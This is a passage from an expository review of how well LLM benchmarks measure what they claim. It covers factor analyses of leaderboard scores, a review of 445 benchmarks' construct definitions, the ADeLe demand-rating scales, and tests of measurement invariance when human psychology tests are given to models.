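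If two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.30 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √0.42, or about 0.46. The benchmarks still don't agree closely, but the raw correlation understates their agreement.

The correction can matter much more than this. When Hardy and colleagues gave each benchmark its own factor, the reliability was 0.84 for IFEval and 0.83 for MATH, but only 0.29 for GPQA and 0.32 for MuSR. At those reliabilities, GPQA and MuSR scores could correlate at no more than about 0.30 even if both measured the same ability. These figures come from small samples of questions, and the full benchmarks would be more reliable. Still, the average GPQA score was only 30 per cent, and guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

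The scoring rule can also add noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked the same models the same questions again, the typical model's result changed on 2.8 per cent of Do-Not-Answer questions but on 25 per cent of TruthfulQA questions. TruthfulQA's scoring method compares each answer with reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail.

Correcting for unreliability removes only the effect of random error. If two benchmarks correlate partly because they share a format, the correction increases that part of the correlation too. Local dependence instead makes the correction too small, because questions with a shared quirk give consistent results, which leads the usual formulas to overestimate the benchmark's reliability.

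### What leftover correlations might reveal

Federiakin suggests that if two apparently unrelated tasks stay correlated after the analyst accounts for general ability, the correlation might reveal how LLMs organise knowledge, or what Federiakin calls their "world models". Researchers could then learn something about these models without examining an LLM's billions of parameters.

Federiakin analyzed average scores on whole benchmarks, treating each benchmark as the other analyses treat a question. The first data set covered 3,792 LLMs on the older version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. All six benchmarks loaded on one factor, with loadings from 0.65 for TruthfulQA to almost 1 for ARC, a set of school science questions. But a single factor fitted the data poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.30, where 0.08 or less is acceptable. Federiakin therefore let pairs of benchmarks share variance outside the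 factor, adding one pair at a time and choosing the one that would improve the fit most.

The first two additions made sense. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA had a leftover correlation of −0.56, perhaps because common-sense expectations can conflict with the facts. MMLU and GSM8K had a leftover correlation of 0.40, probably because both include mathematics. Federiakin stopped after a third addition gave ARC a negative variance, which is impossible.

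On the newer leaderboard, Federiakin analysed the 1,543 LLMs twice, with raw scores and with scores corrected for guessing. The correction sets the score expected from guessing to zero and leaves a perfect score unchanged. One factor fitted better than on the older leaderboard, but the analyses still needed five and four leftover correlations:

| Pair of benchmarks | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
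|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| MATH and MMLU-Pro | 0.21 | not added |
| IFEval and GPQA | −0.21 | not added |
| IFEval and MATH | 0.12 | not added |
| BBH and MuSR | not added | 0.23 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | not added | 0.18 |

Only two pairs appear in both analyses, and Federiakin explains one of them, GPQA and MuSR, differently each time. With raw scores, the explanation is that both require an LLM to handle a lot of context. With corrected scores, it is that both require several steps of reasoning. When researchers can find a plausible explanation for each new result after the fact, the explanations are weak evidence about how LLMs think.

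The choice between raw and corrected scores also affected the rankings. With raw scores, ranking the LLMs by the general factor gave nearly the same order as ranking them by average score. With corrected scores, the factor penalised weak models more heavily. On the older leaderboard, the best models stayed at the top, but those in the middle could move considerably, and many models were too close to separate statistically.

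Federiakin gives two possible reasons why the corrected pattern is hard to interpret: the LLMs are opaque, or the benchmarks' constructs are vaguely defined. But the correction changed neither the LLMs nor the definitions, so these reasons cannot explain why the pattern changed. At least part of the pattern depends on how the analyst processed the scores, which is consistent with the artefact explanation.

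Federiakin argues that noise from guessing had hidden the meaningful pattern, and the reliability of the factor scores did rise from 0.58 to 0.79 after the correction. However, the loading of GPQA fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and that of MuSR from 0.60 to 0.52, and we would not expect loadings to fall if the scores had become less noisy. The analysis used log-odds, log(score / (1 − score)), which stretch differences near zero. On a four-option test, an improvement from 26 to 28 per cent raises the raw log-odds by 0.10 but the corrected log-odds by 1.13. The correction may therefore have magnified the effect of lucky guesses among weak models.

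The negative correlation between IFEval and MuSR remained after the correction, and chat templates may explain it. In Hardy and colleagues' data, models tested with a chat template, which formats a question as a message from a user, did better on what is specific to IFEval and worse on what is specific to MuSR. A leaderboard that mixes models tested with and without chat templates would therefore show a negative correlation. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may weaken looser kinds of reasoning, but their observational data can't establish this.

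Even a stable leftover correlation would describe how LLMs differ from one another, which need not match how knowledge is organised inside any one of them. Federiakin recognises that LLMs with different architectures and training might not share the same loadings, and suggests looking for groups of LLMs with different structures.

Federiakin also admits that unclear construct definitions severely limit what anyone can learn from leftover correlations. If nobody has said which skills MuSR is meant to require, nobody can say whether its correlation with GPQA is surprising. Hardy and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that clearer definitions would help. In their bifactor model, the specific factors for IFEval and MATH, which have well-defined tasks, had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, compared with 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. But IFEval and MATH are also the two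 benchmarks that are not multiple choice, so their higher reliabilities could come from the absence of lucky guesses rather than from better definitions.

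## How benchmarks define what they measure, and what sharper definitions change

If vague definitions make benchmark results hard to interpret, we should find vague definitions in what benchmark designers write, and sharper definitions should make the same results easier to understand. Researchers have studied both predictions.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021), an influential early critique of vague benchmarks, defines a benchmark as data and a metric "conceptualized as representing one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities" (quoted in Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). On this definition, somebody has to explain how the data represent the ability, and critics have said for years that most computer scientists do not explain this clearly.

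Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, counted how often this happens. Theirs is the review of 445 benchmarks that Zhu cites. They selected the papers in four steps:

1. They collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024.
2. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers.
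3. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that did not test what LLMs can do, which left 522.
4. Twenty-nine experts checked these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

The experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper's phenomenon (the review's word for the construct), task, scoring and claims.

| What the experts looked for | Share of papers |
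|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| A widely agreed definition, among papers that gave one | 52.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that only about 41 per cent of the papers gave a definition that most people would accept. The rest gave no definition or defined something that people understand in many ways. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example and say that contested definitions are common in alignment benchmarks. This fits the disagreement that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks.

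The review used a loose standard to count 53.4 per cent of papers as giving evidence of validity. The experts recorded whether the designers gave their own assessment of validity, so a paper could qualify by arguing that its tasks resembled real use. The review also counts 31.2 per cent of papers as comparing their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but in 119 of these papers the benchmark itself was realistic. Only 23 papers compared results from their benchmark with results from a separate, more realistic setting.

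The percentages are also rough. Two experts independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, including some that appear on leaderboards.

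Vague definitions do not necessarily lead designers to exaggerate. The experts judged that designers' claims matched the scope of the definition in 435 cases and exceeded it in 18. Much of the exaggeration may come later, when other people use the scores. GSM8K's designers, for instance, described it as a set of school mathematics problems useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but find its meaning less clear when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

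Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. Their review of papers cannot show this, because a badly defined test may still measure something stable. BBH and MMLU-Pro, for example, rank models almost identically in many different samples, and they would do so however their designers had described what they measure. A carefully defined test can also fail if its items are poor. The review contains no analysis of model scores, so it shows that vague definitions are common but not that they cause the confusing factors. Researchers could test whether they do by checking whether, among benchmarks with the same label, the clearly defined ones agree with one another more than the vaguely defined ones.

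About 61 per cent of the papers described their phenomenon as a composite, and most of those measured the parts separately. The experts did not record whether the designers expected the parts to correlate, so a reader cannot tell whether low correlations would be a problem (the reflective reading) or not (the formative one).

### From a word to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that shows where a definition should enter. It has four levels, which Branford and Kraft illustrate with mathematical ability. For reasoning, they might look like this:

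1. The background concept is everything that people mean by "reasoning", including proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses and planning a journey.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, chosen for a particular purpose.
3. The measurement instrument is the set of items, together with the instructions and the scoring rule.
4. The measurements are the scores.

In an earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third, for example by collecting questions when they have only a rough idea of what reasoning is.

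The missing definition makes a practical difference. Suppose one designer defines reasoning as working out what must be true if the statements in a question are true. Another defines it as finding the best-supported answer to an unfamiliar problem, using anything one knows. They would choose different items, and might even disagree about the correct answer to the same item:

| Question | First definition | Second definition |
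|---|---|---|
| All mammals can fly, and whales are mammals. Can whales fly? | Include it; the answer is "yes" | The answer is "no", if the question belongs in the test at all |
| What comes next in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13? | Leave it out, because no stated rule makes 21 necessary | Include it |
| A patient has a fever, a stiff neck and a rash. What is the likeliest cause? | Leave it out, because it requires medical knowledge | Include it |

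An LLM could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other without any inconsistency. A factor analysis starts from the fourth level, so it cannot show whether such a difference in scores comes from different definitions, poor items or a faulty scoring rule.

Wallach and colleagues also argue that writing the definition down lets people who don't build benchmarks join the debate about what to measure. A doctor who knows nothing about how the test works could still object that the first definition leaves out most of clinical reasoning.

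An explicit definition removes the vagueness but does not guarantee that LLMs have a matching ability. The second definition covers number sequences and medical diagnosis, which LLMs might handle in unrelated ways. The scores could then fall under two factors that nobody can name, even though the definition is clear. That result would be much stronger evidence for the opacity explanation than a similar result from benchmarks without explicit definitions.

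### Rating what each question demands

The most ambitious attempt to supply definitions applies them to existing questions instead of writing new ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It rates every question on 18 scales, from 0 (the question does not require this at all) to 5 or more:

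- Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and mind modelling (working out what other people believe or want).
- Five cover knowledge, for example of natural science or of everyday life.
- Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests.
- Volume reflects how long a competent person would need.

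A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, so a question with four options gets 75 per cent.

Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. A story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scales draw on research into human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Zhou and colleagues left out some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, because they considered them uninformative about machines.

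Rating questions by hand would have taken too long, so GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. As a check, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, and researchers usually consider 0.7 good. This index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones, so it can be high when raters choose nearby levels, even if they order the questions differently. Some disagreements were large. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human consensus for knowledge of applied science was 0, while GPT-4o gave it a 4.

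The ratings also make it possible to describe a single model. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the following steps:

1. At each level of the scale, keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
4. Find the level at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, and call this its ability.

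The largest Llama model in the study has an ability of 4.3 on this scale and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's average score would fall below 40 per cent, but its estimated ability would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change.

Unlike a factor score, this number does not depend on which other models are in the sample, so the method avoids one source of artefacts. It can also measure abilities that factor analysis cannot find. As the ADeLe Team point out, an ability that nearly all models have, or that nearly all lack, produces no differences between models and therefore no factor.

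LLMs could have only one to three abilities and still be very uneven in what they can do, though the ADeLe Team argue that these two claims are inconsistent. If every model is much better at recalling facts than at planning, each is uneven, but a single factor could still explain why some models outperform others on both.

The ability estimates also have problems. A question that rates 4 for both logical reasoning and mathematical knowledge counts towards both curves, so failing it lowers both estimates even if the model lacked only one of the abilities. Each curve also includes an invented point, with no success at level 20, that carries half of the total weight. Some models have estimated abilities above 5, but the rubrics do not distinguish between levels beyond 5, so those estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

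### One label, many levels

A later version appeared in *Nature*. In its supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply the rubrics to 12 benchmarks that people commonly cite as evidence about reasoning. The demands differ greatly:

| Benchmark | Usual level of reasoning demands | What else the questions demand |
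|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | About 1 | Very little |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Low | Very little |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 2 to 3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | About 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied puzzles) | 3 to 4 | Coping with long and unusual questions |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems) | Mostly 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
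| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Mathematical knowledge and long solutions |

These differences explain some apparent contradictions. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored close to 100 per cent on GSM8K, 62 per cent on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13 per cent on the hard half. Somebody could use these results to argue that the model can reason or that it can't. Zhou and colleagues prefer to ask how much a model can reason and at what level of demand it starts to fail.

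Two reasoning benchmarks could also correlate weakly because they differ in difficulty, even if reasoning were a single ability. The same problem complicates Kearns's factors. In that case, the fault is in how people use the label "reasoning", which doesn't indicate how difficult a benchmark is.

GPQA has a different problem. Its hardest questions require more scientific knowledge than its ordinary ones, but no more reasoning. Its designers presented it as a set of expert questions that are hard to answer with a web search, not specifically as a reasoning test. Others, including Anthropic in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since cited it as evidence of reasoning. If many other reasoning benchmarks also depend on knowledge, that could explain why Desai and colleagues found no difference between the two labels.

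The ADeLe Team give 14 benchmarks a validity percentage. The percentages match the number of scales that a benchmark's designers claimed to measure and did measure, divided by the number that they claimed to measure, did measure, or both. SciBench, a science benchmark, has the highest validity at 40 per cent, and nine benchmarks get zero.

Those nine include questions from the LSAT and the SAT, two American admissions tests that professionals have refined over decades. A score of zero for such tests suggests that the criterion is too strict. In the 2025 paper, Zhou and colleagues expect a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on any ability it claims to measure. A test whose questions all required level 3 logic would fail this requirement, even though nobody could pass the test without logic. The low percentages are therefore weaker evidence of vagueness than they appear.

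### Predicting answers to new questions

A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't indicate which questions it will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their ratings can predict this. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this with two predictors that use the question's text and no human categories. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other is a small Llama model trained for the purpose.

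The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly. The figures for six, three and one ratings come from the supplement to the 2026 version.

| What the predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
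| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Text, with a trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Text, with word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 ratings predicted success as well as the Llama model did. Training took 4 seconds for each model being predicted, compared with 300 hours on one graphics processor for Llama. On new tasks and benchmarks, the ratings did better than both text-based methods. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual success rates on familiar tasks by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 3 and 4 points for the other two methods.

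The choice of annotator matters little as long as the annotator is a capable model. When DeepSeek-V3 applied the rubrics instead of GPT-4o, the AUC on familiar tasks was 0.835. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict with either set of ratings, so its predictability does not come from having rated the questions itself.

For the general difficulty row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this single rating predicted slightly better than the trained Llama model and improved on guessing by about 80 per cent as much as all 19 ratings together did. Beating the text-based methods on new benchmarks therefore doesn't show that the 18 categories are right, because a single number without categories can do the same.

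The detailed scales do improve predictions, especially on familiar tasks, but part of the gain could come from something other than the abilities they name. A set of 19 ratings is less noisy than a single rating, and unguessability depends largely on the number of answer options, which doesn't measure reasoning. A fairer comparison would give the predictor many separate ratings of general difficulty, along with unguessability, and then check whether adding the named abilities still improved the predictions.

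### Does ADeLe support the vagueness explanation?

ADeLe describes the questions more precisely without changing them or the models, and results that had looked contradictory then make more sense. We would expect this if vague definitions were what made the results hard to interpret. If LLMs worked in ways that had nothing to do with human categories, ratings based on those categories should predict little beyond general difficulty.

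But good predictions do not show that the abilities are named correctly. The random forest learns from each model's own successes and failures, so it can use any consistent relationship between the ratings and the answers, even a counterintuitive one. If a model did better on questions with higher ratings for social understanding, the forest would still predict well, although the rating would no longer be a demand in any ordinary sense.

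A simpler method in the supplement tests the named abilities more directly. It compares the model's ability aᵢ on each scale with the question's demand dᵢ, and turns the difference into a probability:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − dᵢ))

It then combines the 18 probabilities with the chance of a lucky guess. An ordinary average would let strengths make up for a weakness, while a geometric mean would lower the prediction more for one serious weakness. If a question had only two demands, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average would be 0.5 and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) would be 0.3. The best version falls between these two means and has an AUC of 0.757.

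The formula's score of 0.757 is clearly better than chance, and better than the 0.70 and 0.67 that it achieves with two other classifications. One is Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by educational goals such as recall and analysis. The other sorts tasks by use, such as summarising or reviewing work. But 0.757 is well below the random forest's 0.839, and not far above the 0.729 that a random forest achieves with one difficulty rating. Much of ADeLe's accuracy therefore comes from patterns that the trained predictor finds, rather than from directly comparing abilities with demands.

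The ADeLe Team say that the initial choice of categories matters little, provided that researchers check which ones predict a model's results. The other two classifications did poorly, which shows that the choice matters to some extent, although both are also much coarser than ADeLe. If several detailed classifications would predict about equally well, ADeLe's success is evidence for careful description in general, but is little evidence about which abilities LLMs have.

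Researchers could also use ADeLe to test whether questions that share a definition give more similar results than questions that share only a label. They could select two sets of questions from different benchmarks, all rated level 4 for logical reasoning and low on everything else, and check whether models rank similarly on both. However, Zhou and colleagues found few questions that demand a lot of reasoning and little else.

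### What human categories could miss

The rubrics describe what a person would need to answer a question, and an LLM may not need the same things. For example, both the human raters and GPT-4o placed a question about a celebrity who is the subject of gossip at level 5 for mind modelling. If she stays silent, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The task is to choose what must follow, which is that she cannot stop the damage. A reader may think about the feelings and beliefs of the people involved, but the answer also follows from the two statements by simple logic.

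This complicates one of the study's more surprising findings, that models trained to reason step by step are better at mind modelling. These models may only be better at logic, which also solves many of the questions about people. Zhou and colleagues advise caution because only about 300 questions contributed to this result.

ADeLe would also miss the pattern in the bAbI deduction task, where models favoured certain animals as answers. All the questions have the same form, so the rubrics should give them nearly identical ratings, and the predictor would give about the same chance of success whether the correct answer was "wolf" or "sheep". Zhou and colleagues similarly acknowledge that two phrasings of a question can lead a model to different answers but would usually receive the same ratings.

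Atypicality is a partial exception, since it is meant to capture whether a model might have memorised a question. But GPT-4o estimates it by judging how common the question seems, not by searching the training data. Volume depends on how long a task would take a person, even though a computer may do a long task quickly.

The trained Llama model provides some evidence about how much the human categories miss, because it could use any feature of the text, including those people have no name for. If such unfamiliar features strongly affected which questions models get right, the Llama model should have predicted better than the ratings on familiar tasks, where it had similar examples to learn from. It only matched them, which suggests that these features don't have a large effect, but a small model may be poor at finding them. A better test would give one predictor both the ratings and the text.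 If adding the text greatly improved the predictions, the questions where they improved would show where the human categories fall short.

Some results also differ between developers. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' performance and the fifth for OpenAI's, but it was not among the top ten for DeepSeek's. This could mean that the models fail for different reasons, or only that most of the questions were too easy or too hard for some models to reveal the limits of their logical reasoning.

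The ratings are least informative about the strongest models. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, and much stronger models are now available. On new benchmarks, predictions also worsened most for the models that reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of very hard questions, and the ADeLe Team have called for a new version.

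Other researchers have reused the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025) applies 16 of the 18 scales, all except atypicality and volume, to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. This saves computing time, but it means using the same human categories to choose the questions as well as to interpret the results. A peculiarity of LLMs that the scales do not describe would be harder to discover, because nobody would have selected questions that reveal it.

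## Giving models tests built for humans

Psychologists have spent decades refining some tests and checking how people's scores on them correlate. If scores on one of these tests have a clear structure in people but a different one in LLMs, it is harder to blame the test alone, because the same questions worked for people. The opacity explanation predicts this result. The researcher Olawale Salaudeen, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that very different traits explain the behaviour of AI models and of people.

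### What measurement invariance requires

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human tests to LLMs with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead. To find out whether a score means the same thing for LLMs as for people, they recommend checking measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two populations. They write the score on item i as:

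Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the test-taker's position on the construct, such as arithmetic skill. The loading λᵢ is how much the score rises when ξ rises by one unit, the intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is noise. A researcher estimates these quantities separately for people and LLMs, then compares them. Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

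| Level | What must match in the two populations | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The overall structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How the construct relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | The variance of the noise | Whole distributions of scores |

Suppose a school word problem is widely available online. An LLM may then be more likely to solve it than a pupil with the same arithmetic skill. If so, the problem's intercept is higher for LLMs, so scalar invariance fails and a higher average score no longer shows greater skill. If every LLM has memorised the answer, skill makes no difference to their scores on the problem, so its loading is close to zero for LLMs and metric invariance fails too.

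Sühr and colleagues conclude that when a test is not invariant, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the two groups. This resembles the choice between vaguely defined constructs and opaque models, although a test can be flawed even when its construct is clearly defined.

Invariance can also fail between LLMs. MMLU contains 1,763 law questions but only 303 chemistry questions, so a developer could raise a model's score considerably by training it on law, and few people would say this had raised its general intelligence. Factor analyses of leaderboards assume that every LLM has the same loadings, a form of metric invariance that few researchers have checked.

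The main example in Sühr and colleagues is a questionnaire item that asks people to rate how inventive they are, from a test of the "Big Five" personality traits. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and at most 0.22 on the other four traits. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the item's loading on open-mindedness was only 0.25, about the same as its loading on neuroticism. Open-mindedness therefore accounted for 36 per cent (0.60 squared) of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6 per cent (0.25 squared) in GPT-4's.

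Sühr and colleagues say that the item might work badly for LLMs, or that open-mindedness might not be a meaningful concept for them. In either case, they say, nobody should use the item to measure an LLM's personality. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to use the test, but it doesn't settle whether the results are hard to interpret because the models are opaque or because the test is faulty.

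A third possibility is that GPT-4's 100 runs differed less in open-mindedness than people do. These loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the test-takers differ in the trait. If the relation between open-mindedness and the answer were exactly the same as in people, but the runs varied only about a third as much in open-mindedness, the standardised loading would fall from 0.60 to about 0.25 even though metric invariance held. GPT-4 did give the same answer every time to 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items.

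### Human-like effects, different errors

Ability tests have right answers, so they are closer to ordinary benchmarks than personality questionnaires are. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight LLMs text versions of 13 standard types of psychology experiment and compared the results with published data on people.

One test was the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue and must name the colour of the ink. In the text version, a label states the ink colour. Another was the 2-back task, in which the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match an earlier letter other than the one two places back.

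LLMs showed the same effects as people in both tasks. They made more errors when the word and the colour conflicted, and they said "match" more often for lures than for ordinary letters that matched nothing. But their errors were very different:

| Measure | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: correct answers when word and colour conflict | 93% | 56% |
| Stroop: answers that repeat the word instead of the colour | 4% | 38% |
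| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| 2-back: gap between "match" answers to true matches and to lures | 37 points | 5 points |
| Nine digits repeated in order | 33% correct | 75% correct |
| Three digits repeated backwards | 96% correct | 61% correct |

On the Stroop task, LLMs often answered with the word itself instead of its color, which people rarely do. A researcher who checked only whether conflict between the word and its color lowered accuracy would still have found LLMs human-like.

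Some of these differences reflect the weakness of small models. Among the nine LLMs with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict lowered Stroop accuracy by only 4 points more than it did in people, compared with 32 points more across all 54 LLMs. But the excess of false alarms in the 2-back task did not shrink in these larger models. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so the results may not describe the strongest LLMs.

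Other differences come from turning the experiments into text. A person must remember the nine digits, while an LLM only has to copy them from its prompt. In a word-learning test, LLMs recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people, and then did not improve, because the list was still in their prompt. Hou and colleagues therefore do not treat these scores as measures of memory. No people took the text versions, so the study cannot separate the effect of the new format from the difference between people and LLMs.

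### Do human categories group LLMs' scores?

Hou and colleagues had sorted the 13 paradigms into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). If these groups describe abilities that LLMs have, an LLM's scores on two working-memory tasks should help to predict its score on a third, even after accounting for how strong it is in general. They tested this in four steps:

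1. Leave out one model family and estimate everything from the others.
2. Predict each of the missing family's task scores from the general component of the other 12 tasks.
3. Predict the scores again, adding the family's results on other tasks in the same group.
4. Compare the errors, then repeat the procedure with all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of these sizes.

The human categories reduced the error by 3 per cent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0. About 15 per cent of the random groupings did at least as well, so the categories had no reliable advantage over chance.

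The test would probably have detected categories that mattered as much as they do in people. Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as strong as those in people, and in 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5 per cent of random groupings matched the correct one. The failure in LLMs is therefore more informative than most null results, and it gives the opacity explanation some support.

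The direct comparison with people is weaker. Among 345 people who had taken five of the tasks, tasks in the same category correlated more strongly than tasks in different categories, by 0.16 on average. In LLMs the figure was −0.02, but the interval for the difference between people and LLMs ran from −0.10 to 0.37. The categories do not separate people's scores very sharply either, at least on these tasks. The "working memory" tasks also no longer require much memory in their text versions, so there is less reason to expect LLMs' scores on them to correlate.

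Model size was clearly related to the scores, unlike the human categories. The first principal component accounted for 39 per cent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of size. Its share of the variance fell to 27 per cent after adjustment for size.

### When different questions are hard

If different questions are hard for people and for LLMs, equal scores may not mean equal ability. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) compared how difficult 828 exam questions were for human candidates and for 12 configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The questions came from the January 2026 exams that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists take to enter specialist training.

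The best configuration answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly. The share of people who got a question right had a correlation of 0.40 with the share of LLM configurations that did. LLMs scored much higher than people overall, which could weaken the correlation by itself, but a uniform advantage does not explain a value as low as 0.40. A simulation in which LLMs had the same advantage over people on every question predicted a correlation of 0.63.

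Images explain some of the mismatch, because LLMs did worse on questions that came with an image, even when they were given the image. The estimates of difficulty for LLMs are also rough, because they come from one run each of a few closely related models, and all 12 configurations answered the same 81 per cent of the questions correctly. García-Hidalgo concludes that a high score is not the same evidence of competence for an LLM as for a person, but not that the exams are invalid for people.

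LLMs also perform unevenly on intelligence tests. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that LLMs did very well on verbal reasoning but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles. This is a difference in average scores, not in structure, since a single factor could still explain why some LLMs outperform others on all of these tasks.

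### People and LLMs on the same four axes

An extension of Epoch AI's capability index from the summer of 2026 adds human groups, from average people to committees of experts, and a single scale cannot accommodate them. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA, while many LLMs do the opposite. The extension therefore estimates four abilities for every test-taker:

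| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best LLMs compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unknown, because recent LLMs have not taken them |

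Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one did, so people and LLMs clearly differ in more than overall strength. The particular axes are less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis at first found different axes. They agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that newer versions of a model tend to be better than older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

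The analysis cannot show whether the four abilities are the same in people and LLMs. It gives each benchmark one set of loadings and one difficulty for all test-takers, so it assumes measurement invariance. If people solved ARC-AGI puzzles by noticing shapes and LLMs solved them by searching through possible rules, both would still receive a score for "fluid intelligence". García-Hidalgo's results are a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for medical exams.

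### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have tested invariance most often with questionnaires. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compares 365 people's answers to two questionnaires with those of three GPT models, each of which answered about 400 times. One measured six personality traits with ten items each, and the other measured "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

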